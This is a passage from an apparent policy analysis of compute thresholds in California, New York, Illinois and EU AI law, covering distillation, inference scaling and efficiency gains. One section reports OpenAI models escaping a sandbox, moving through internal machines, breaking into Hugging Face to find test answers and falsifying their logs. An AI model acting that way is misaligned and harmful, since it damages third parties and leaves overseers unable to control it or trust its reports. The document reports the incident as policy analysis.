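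Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets rewards for good answers) as well as pre-training. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. If the company instead makes three versions from the same base, using 2 × 10^25 operations on each, it uses 1.3 × 10^26 altogether. But each version's total is only 9 × 10^25, so none is a frontier model. The statute has no counterpart to the European Commission's detailed rules on synthetic data and merged models, which leaves companies more room to choose their own counting method when a model is near the line.

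The duties depend on both numbers. According to National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents and set up channels for whistleblowers. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model would not be fined for failing to meet its reporting duties.

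Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly's analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether the Legislature should update the definitions. The department must consider factors such as whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

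These criteria are sensible and overlap with three of the five tests of enforceability, but the review is narrow. The public comment form for the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists only three terms (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer) and leaves out the definitions of a foundation model and a critical safety incident. The department can also only recommend changes, whereas the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. California's threshold is therefore more rigid than the one in either that bill or the EU AI Act.

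### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's RAISE Act originally combined the compute threshold with a training-cost test of about $100 million. It also covered smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build, a provision aimed at models distilled from a frontier model. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* treats such differences between state laws as the start of a patchwork that companies would find hard to follow. It also describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which would cover any company that had spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

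New York's bill also defined a reportable incident more broadly than California's law, as Winshell (2025) explained in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* while the bill awaited the governor's decision. The definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if nobody was injured, as long as this was evidence of a greater risk of serious harm.

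The March 2026 amendments gave New York's act the same compute and revenue figures as California's, and Illinois adopted them too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups the three laws with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks. Companies benefit from a single definition, but if California's threshold is in the wrong place, so are New York's and Illinois's, and three legislatures have to fix it.

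### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion itself, counted more than 17,000 automated actions. Mission Local reports that an independent investigation later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents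 had falsified parts of their activity logs.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. That could easily be mistaken for a remark about training compute. Mission Local and KQED both explain it by the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

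- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as an incident with at least 50 deaths, losses above $1 billion, or a chemical or biological weapon
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

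Deception is the closest fit, given the falsified logs. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion may not apply, since OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, and deceiving OpenAI is a different behaviour. But a company would have to read the law against its own interest to conclude this within the 15-day reporting deadline.

All four categories refer to a frontier model, so the attack would also have been out of scope if the models involved fell below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Those models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. A lower threshold would not have been enough to make the attack reportable, because the incident definition excluded it regardless of how much compute was used to train the models.

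State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it could be triggered in several ways. SB 1047 had the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations, so any advantage must have come from its other provisions, such as broader coverage of incidents and annual outside audits. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047's focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold but had fewer safeguards.

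OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. These requirements would address the stage at which the July attack happened, but they would still apply only to models that the law covers.

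### California's November recommendations

In September Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes, including how to extend incident reporting to what his order called "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's main proposals are state safety standards to replace those that companies write for themselves, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to develop more capable AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and would have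 to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

Neither summary gives a new figure for training compute. The governor's announcement proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, that would need no compute threshold and would cover a two-person start-up. The announcement also refers to oversight of "powerful AI models", and CalMatters describes the shutdown duty as applying to developers of large AI systems. A bill would have to define whom it covers more precisely. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published the week before, lists which companies the policies should cover among the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

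The proposal to disclose computing power used for automated research departs slightly from SB 53, because the disclosed figure would measure a company's activity over time. A company could not lower it by dividing its work among several models, as in the example of the three versions.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on December 4 that people outside the company generally overestimate how much computation it uses to train its models. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took considerably less. The models below 10^26 included some that advanced the frontier of AI ability. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

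If this is right, SB 53 has been missing some of the models it was written to cover. The word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model passed 10^26, which would make Anthropic a frontier developer. But the law's duties apply largely to frontier models. Anthropic would have to publish a transparency report for the model above that threshold but could release an equally capable model below it without one. The same gap applies to incident reporting, even when an incident kills someone.

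Anthropic gave no figures for individual models and did not say how it had counted. The method could matter for a model near the line, because a total that leaves out reinforcement learning would be lower than the one SB 53 requires. Outsiders cannot check the claim, since the leading companies normally keep their training compute secret. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this much put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. The disclosure may also help the company, which had filed to sell shares to the public by October, because frontier models that are cheap to train are good news for investors. But he used the disclosure to argue for a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, which makes the disclosure harder to dismiss as self-serving.

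Earlier evidence supports this. In early 2025, Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. They may well have been, but most of the 2026 models evidently were not big enough to cross the line.

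Outside analysts could only estimate how many models were above the line. Soon after SB 53 became law, analysts cited by Carnegie Endowment thought that only a few were. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as reaching only a handful of actors. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A company that concludes its models are below the line does not have to tell the state or show its calculations.

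Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, repeated the claim on the same day, so his statement is not independent confirmation. He was responding to a different proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, to use pre-training loss as a speed limit for the industry. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he used against it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 model a slightly worse 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A limit on loss would have restrained the weaker model first. SB 53 is less exposed to this error because its compute count includes reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the difference between the two models. Still, a measure of how a company trained its models may not rank them by what they can do.

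McCandlish also blamed reliance on the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack out of scope, and attributed this finding to California's report. The state's explanation in August gave a different cause. Both could be true if at least one of the models was below 10^26. But under the wording of the incident definition, lowering the threshold would not bring such an attack into scope, although McCandlish's account alone suggests that it would.

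### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed covering large developers' models from 10^25 operations, the EU's figure. McCandlish argued that regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

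Anthropic is seeking a federal law, which makes the choice of threshold more consequential, because if the law overrode state rules, no state could correct an outdated number. A bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would permanently displace state rules and reserve full licensing for companies with very large revenue and AI spending. *AI #179 Part 2*, a blog post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes it as essentially a federal version of the California and New York laws. Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, was a variation on that act. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would override.

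David Sacks, an investor who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller firms. He said the leading models used about 10^27, which would put Anthropic's proposed threshold at 1% of that level. This conflicts with McCandlish's account that some frontier models took less than 10^26. If Anthropic's disclosure is accurate, 10^27 cannot be right for leading models in general, though it could be about right for some of Anthropic's rivals. McCandlish said that Anthropic does not know its rivals' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

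The simplest reply to Sacks is that the proposal applies only to large developers. If "large" means what it does in SB 53, a start-up with $20 million in revenue could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and have no new obligations. Without the revenue test, Sacks would have a strong case, because a well-funded start-up can afford a run of 10^25 operations. McCandlish replied that the lower line would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Any large company that sells its models in Europe also already has to estimate whether they pass 10^25 operations and notify the Commission if they do, although the two laws have slightly different rules for counting operations.

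Sacks's objection still has some force. A company with $600 million in revenue is large under SB 53 but tiny compared with OpenAI. Once the compute threshold was in place, lawmakers could also later lower or remove the revenue test. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, raised a similar concern about OpenAI's request for stronger rules. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if the rules eventually applied to more companies, the cost of staff and monitoring could become a "moat" protecting the established ones. OpenAI had made the same argument a year earlier, telling Newsom that early-stage teams often could not absorb compliance costs. Kimura acknowledged that the safeguards might still be necessary.

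How much these burdens matter depends on what the law requires. Publishing a transparency report about a model that a company has already tested takes little extra work. Continuously monitoring every training run takes much more, and OpenAI says that its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A threshold of 10^25 is easy to defend for the reports that SB 53 now requires, but it would need a new justification if the Legislature also used it for the November recommendations.

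### What a lower number would repair

The following invented cases show the effect of the compute threshold separately from that of the incident definition. Each involves a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The wider definition in the last column would cover unauthorised break-ins that injure nobody, including those that start during an evaluation.

| Case | SB 53 now | Line lowered to 10^25 | Wider incident definition, line still at 10^26 |
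|---|---|---|---|
| The company releases a capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | No transparency report | Transparency report | No transparency report |
| That model breaks into another company's servers | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations does the same | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| An equally capable model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations does the same | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

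For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the break-in becomes reportable only if California makes both changes. If Anthropic's account is accurate, models in that range are now among the most capable in the world. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile, and it would be quick, since the Legislature would only have to replace one number and every company could tell whether it was covered.

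Lowering the threshold might not work for long. Suppose the computation needed to reach a certain level of ability falls to a third each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. A developer could match a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 in 2027 and 10^25 in 2028, when the new model would no longer exceed the lower threshold. Models matching the Claude models that were already well below 10^26 would reach that point sooner. The threshold could be lowered again after each yearly review, but each reduction would need a vote and would cover more models that are far from the frontier.

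SB 53 would still not cover a capable model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations. In Europe, the Commission could designate such a model, though slowly and with limited staff. California has no procedure for this, and the company would not have to report to the state, so officials might first learn what the model could do from its victims, as Hugging Face did in July.

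## Reasoning and distilled models: capability gained outside the counted training run

A training count covers the operations that went into one model. It leaves out the operations the finished model uses to work out an answer, and usually most of those that went into other models it learned from. It also doesn't measure efficiency, so the same count corresponds to more ability each year as developers find better methods. Companies use these methods mainly because they make models better or cheaper to run, and would use them even if no law had a threshold.

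### Longer reasoning and repeated sampling

Neither the EU nor the three US states add inference compute, the operations a finished model uses to answer users, to the training count.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways of turning inference compute into better answers. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In parallel scaling, it makes many independent attempts, and a program takes the most common answer or a checker picks the best one. Parallel scaling needs no further training, so anyone who can run the model can try it.

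Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, collected estimates of how much training a developer can replace by using more compute at inference. On one mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts improved a model's results about as much as five times the training compute. For most abilities, they estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute replaces about a hundredfold increase in training compute, after which the gains usually stop. In mathematics and programming, the gains continue for longer, and 100,000 to a million times the inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute.

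Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb based partly on the same earlier analysis, which Villalobos co-wrote. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

Under the rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times the normal inference should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which Ord rounds to 10^27. The model's actual training compute is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the states'.

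The extra inference would be hard to notice. Ord's rough figures for a model at the level of GPT-4 are a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. At two operations per parameter for each token, spending 100,000 times the usual amount on one question would cost:

2 × 10^12 × (10^3 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about a week of computation on one A100 chip at its rated speed, and roughly one 300,000th of the compute that trained the model. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the higher cost per request may deter developers. This cost seriously constrains a chatbot with millions of users, but not someone with a single valuable problem to solve.

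Ord's main reservation is that many inference methods reach a plateau that extra computation cannot overcome. A model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Raising the plateau takes research, but that research was moving quickly when Ord wrote. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the small reasoning model o1-mini. The gains also vary by task, and are largest where a solution is easy to check or would take a person a long time to find. Hacking often fits both descriptions (an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, for example), so the plateau may offer the least protection against one of the main harms these laws are meant to prevent.

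Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the EU threshold might miss the real source of a reasoning model's ability unless the Act's reference to cumulative training compute was interpreted quite broadly. The Commission's later guidelines partly address this by counting the compute used to train a model to reason, but they don't count the compute it uses to reason for users.

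### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Laws that count post-training compute still weight every operation equally, although some operations add far more ability than others. In a 2025 essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with reasoning training added. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard competition mathematics, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Some of the improvement came from longer reasoning at run time rather than from training.

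DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a 2024 mathematics competition over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. This comparison is cleaner because both scores come from the same training run.

Such large gains undermine Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal that US law count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, so that routine adjustments stay exempt. They based the figure on pre-training scaling laws, under which about 14.4% more compute lowers a model's error by 2%, the smallest change they considered statistically reliable. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the rule would have exempted o1's reasoning training. The EU and California avoid this problem by counting all of a developer's own post-training compute, but the EU's one-third test for outside companies that modify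 a model is even more lenient than 15%.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first main GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New reasoning methods let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pre-training, with post-training unchanged. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply these methods to a larger model, so it applied them to a smaller one.

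These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough figure based on limited data. Still, the break from the earlier trend is large. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that if OpenAI had continued to scale as before, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training, ten times the US states' threshold.

Some reasoning models appear to be below even the EU's threshold. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum post, estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 used 37 billion parameters for each token and about 15 trillion training tokens. The usual shortcut gives:

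C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If reinforcement learning added another fifth, as it did for R1-Zero, the total would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold for the EU's presumption.

### Distillation, reuse and expansion

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". That output may be only the teacher's finished text, or it may also include the probability the teacher gave to each possible next token, which carries more information. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

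Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut training compute by up to tenfold, but the results they cite vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. MiniMA, distilled from one of Meta's Llama 2 models, took 50 times less compute. Some of their other examples show reductions in model size rather than training compute. Most of the models are also tiny by current standards, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments were not designed to measure compute savings.

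They group distillation with two other ways of reusing a model, both developed for reinforcement-learning agents. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent, which can go on to outperform them. One such agent matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. Reincarnation uses an earlier agent's training to speed up a new agent's. It cut the compute needed to match the earlier agent by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to beat it by a factor of only two to five.

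In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training, so the larger model starts with the smaller one's capabilities. Reported reductions in training compute range from 20% to 76%, or about a factor of four at most. This gap is the easiest to deal with, because the reduction is modest and the EU already counts the computation used to train the existing weights.

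Distillation leaves a larger gap because the EU excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A company could train a teacher well above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student trained below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos call this the "incognito" model and note that the tactic depends on whether authorities check unreleased models. A company can also do this without trying to avoid the law, usually because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth.

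Other models contribute to training in less direct ways. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, much of it with GPT-4o, took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. Kimi K2's developers, in China, used models to build practice environments with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Reward models, whose training the EU does not count, also affect what the final model can do.

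Ord describes how a company could combine inference and distillation to improve a model repeatedly. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go this way, starting with an untrained network. A search program used the network thousands of times to find better moves than the network would choose on its own. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days the network played at about the level of a human professional without any search, and far better than any human with it. Ord is unsure whether the method would work for language models, where it could stall early. If it did, the inference would happen during training, and the EU would count most of it.

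A company could still improve a model a great deal before anyone outside knew. The EU's duty to notify the Commission would help if the company intends to sell the model in Europe, because it can apply before training ends. Ord had assumed that EU oversight would begin only at deployment.

### How quickly a fixed threshold loses its meaning

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year, that compute falls tenfold in 1 / log10(r) years. This takes 2.1 years if r is 3 and 1.3 years if r is 6. After that time, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute can do what a model at the threshold could do at the start.

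Estimates of r vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on a single scale of ability using results from 38 benchmarks. To estimate how much ability extra compute adds when the method stays the same, they used three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better methods. The estimated annual improvement was fourfold using Llama 2 but twentyfold using Llama 3.1, and the full range of uncertainty ran from no improvement to fiftyfold.

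Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examines the cost of running models rather than training them. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, cites its estimate of about threefold, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, alongside two similar figures. One of those is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds both the data and the model size fixed and finds only 1.6-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an AI safety research institute, looks at the cheapest models to reach a given level of ability and finds about sixtyfold.

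| Annual fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Time for a threshold to lose a factor of ten | Compute needed after two years to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 4.9 years | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

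After two years at the threefold rate, the matching model's training compute is still just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. At the sixfold rate, it is well below that threshold. At the sixtyfold rate, it is below 10^23, which the Commission uses as an indicator that a model is general-purpose.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" and says that changing some statistical assumptions could shift them by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data may explain more of the improvement than better algorithms do. This distinction hardly matters for a threshold, since either lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. The catch-up rate is the estimate closest to what a legislator needs to know, which is how little compute a latecomer needs, but it is also the most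 extreme.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect compute thresholds to erode more slowly among small developers. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model, the ones they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, from about eightfold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. A developer with few chips may therefore gain much less from new methods than the headline rates imply. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about large models are extrapolations.

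Legislators could lower the threshold regularly as efficiency improves. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-writers accept that this might work if only pre-training methods were improving. They doubt it is enough when the whole training process is changing, because nobody knows how much ability each new use of compute adds. *The Closing Window* (2026) identifies a more basic limit. If a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, no threshold could separate that training run from ordinary computing.

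### The case that the strongest models still need the most compute

A company with a large budget can use every efficient method that a small one can, at greater scale. Epoch AI therefore expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute, even if compute predicts any single model's ability poorly. If so, compute would be an adequate measure for a threshold that only selects models for closer examination.

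*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* supports this with a comparison of eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. The relationship between their compute and benchmark scores predicts how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4, given about ten times the pre-training. GPT-4.5 improved by at least that much. On this evidence, more pre-training still makes models better, and companies moved away from it because other methods offered more improvement for the money.

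That advantage may be temporary. When Epoch AI wrote about GPT-5 in September 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it matches pre-training after eight months. After that, a company can scale it further only by greatly increasing the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. With such growth, counted training compute would again reflect much of the ability it now misses.

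The record so far is less reassuring. By Epoch AI's own account, most of the best models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, which would amount to more than fiftyfold growth over that period. Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the larger models, did not clearly beat its best competitors. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations, which suggests that the gap had not closed a year later.

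Even if the defence is right, it supports a threshold that moves with the leading models. A fixed threshold can cover today's strongest models and still miss next year's models that reach the same dangerous abilities with less compute. Caputo adds that regulators have probably relied on knowing the few companies at the frontier, and that many more companies may reach it if ability no longer depends on enormous training runs.

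### Training spread over many sites

Decentralised training divides one training run among several data centres. This makes the total compute harder for an outsider to check, although the legal count is unchanged because an operation counts wherever it takes place. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter essay written soon after the veto of SB 1047, uses that bill as an example. The bill would have required data centres to verify the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. Suppose a developer needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations and rents 3 × 10^25 from each of four companies. The model is above the US states' threshold, but each company sees only a quarter of the run and has no reason to check the customer.

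Large developers already train across separate clusters. OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5. Regulators already know about companies of that size. An unknown developer that splits its work among several unrelated providers is a harder case, though the essay says it is unclear whether this would ever be practical. The chips must constantly exchange model updates, long distances slow the exchange, and different owners may have incompatible hardware. The essay describes training on millions of home computers as unlikely.

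To restore the check, cloud companies would have to combine their records for each customer, including customers that rent under several names. Even this would miss developers that use their own chips.

### Counting the teacher and lowering the line

Pistillo and Villalobos would cover a distilled model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student used. To apply this rule, a regulator would need a record of every model whose outputs went into the training data, and the training compute of each. A developer that buys outputs from a rival does not know how much compute the rival used, and the rival may not know that its customer is training a student. Developers also collect some AI-written text by accident when they gather training data from the web.

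The rule would also be too broad. Six people built Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. If GPT-4 had been above the threshold, Orca's developers would have had the same duties as GPT-4's. New York's original bill reduced this problem by covering a distilled model only if it cost at least $5 million. Another option would be to count only teacher models that the same company trained. The regulator could then get all the records from that company, and the rule would cover distillation from a hidden teacher but not from a competitor's model.

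Their alternative is to divide the threshold by the likely saving, which would put it at 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU for models made by distillation or similar reuse. The regulator would only need to know that the developer had used such a technique. But measured savings range from two and a half to fifty times, so a tenfold reduction would be too strict for some models and too lenient for others. As distillation becomes normal practice, the lower threshold would also apply to most new models.

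Ord suggests a similar rule for reasoning, which would keep 10^26 for ordinary models but also cover models above perhaps 10^24 if their developer has trained them to benefit from large amounts of inference. A regulator would need to see how the developer did its post-training and decide what counts as reasoning training. Ord concedes that this makes the rule more complicated and its boundaries less clear. The exception would also have largely replaced the rule by now, because every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Lowering the threshold for everyone would have nearly the same effect and be easier to enforce.

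Either version would cover the DeepSeek model described above. But a threshold of 10^24 operations would also impose duties written for the largest laboratories on small companies that add reasoning to someone else's open model. At R1-Zero's ratio, reasoning training for a base model trained with 10^24 operations takes about 2 × 10^23 more, which would cost only about $140,000 at the optimistic chip price that Heim and Koessler assumed.

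### Counting inference

A combined measure would convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the count. In Pistillo and Villalobos's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 at inference, but its developer raises this to 10^15. They treat the increase as three orders of magnitude, though it is four, and count it as two orders of magnitude more training compute, for a total of 10^26. Ord's rule, applied to all four orders, gives about 6 × 10^26. The US states' laws set the threshold at more than 10^26, which the model just misses by Pistillo and Villalobos's calculation but clearly exceeds by Ord's rule.

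To apply such a measure, a regulator would need to see how much inference each request uses and for what kind of task, since the exchange rate is different for mathematics and programming. Most inference happens after release, and the user often decides how much to use, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord objects that training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while the measure would regulate dangerous uses of them, which is harder. A developer could instead report the largest amount of inference it offers to any customer, which would give one figure per model. That would not work for models with freely downloadable weights, because their developers do not control how long anyone runs them.

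Duties on large-scale inference would apply to the companies that run models and would not change how training compute is counted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms that such duties could use. Fifteen use technology that is already in commercial use, though Ansari stresses that this does not make them reliable enough for regulation. The most relevant are the records that providers keep for billing, which show the number of input, output and hidden reasoning tokens for each request and the account that sent it. An authority could require providers to keep these records, report very large jobs and verify who ordered them.

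Token counts alone are not enough to calculate compute, because a token from a large model takes far more operations than one from a small model. The authority would also need the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which companies often keep secret. And the duty would have to apply to single tasks or customers instead of a provider's total, because a popular chatbot could exceed a limit on total inference by answering simple questions. By Ord's rough arithmetic, a model's total inference compute overtakes its training compute after about ten billion ordinary answers. But a limit on single tasks is easier to evade, since someone who wants a million attempts at a problem can divide them among many accounts.

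The records also depend on the provider's honesty. Ansari estimates that secure hardware that certifies which model produced an answer could be ready in two to three years, while cryptographic proof of the computation needs perhaps five to ten years of research. Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a state that runs the model itself. These ratings are mainly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

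When people run an open model on their own computers, no provider has records of its use to inspect. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that new frontier abilities will be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, partly through open models that run on a personal computer. If so, duties on inference providers would cover a new ability only briefly before people could use it without a provider.

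## Specialist models, alone and combined into general systems

A model can also need little training compute because it does only one kind of work. Such a specialist may be dangerous in its own field without being general, and several specialists together may do things that none can do alone. Compute thresholds handle both cases badly. So do most other tests in current law, because they depend on whether a single model is general.

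### A lower line for biology

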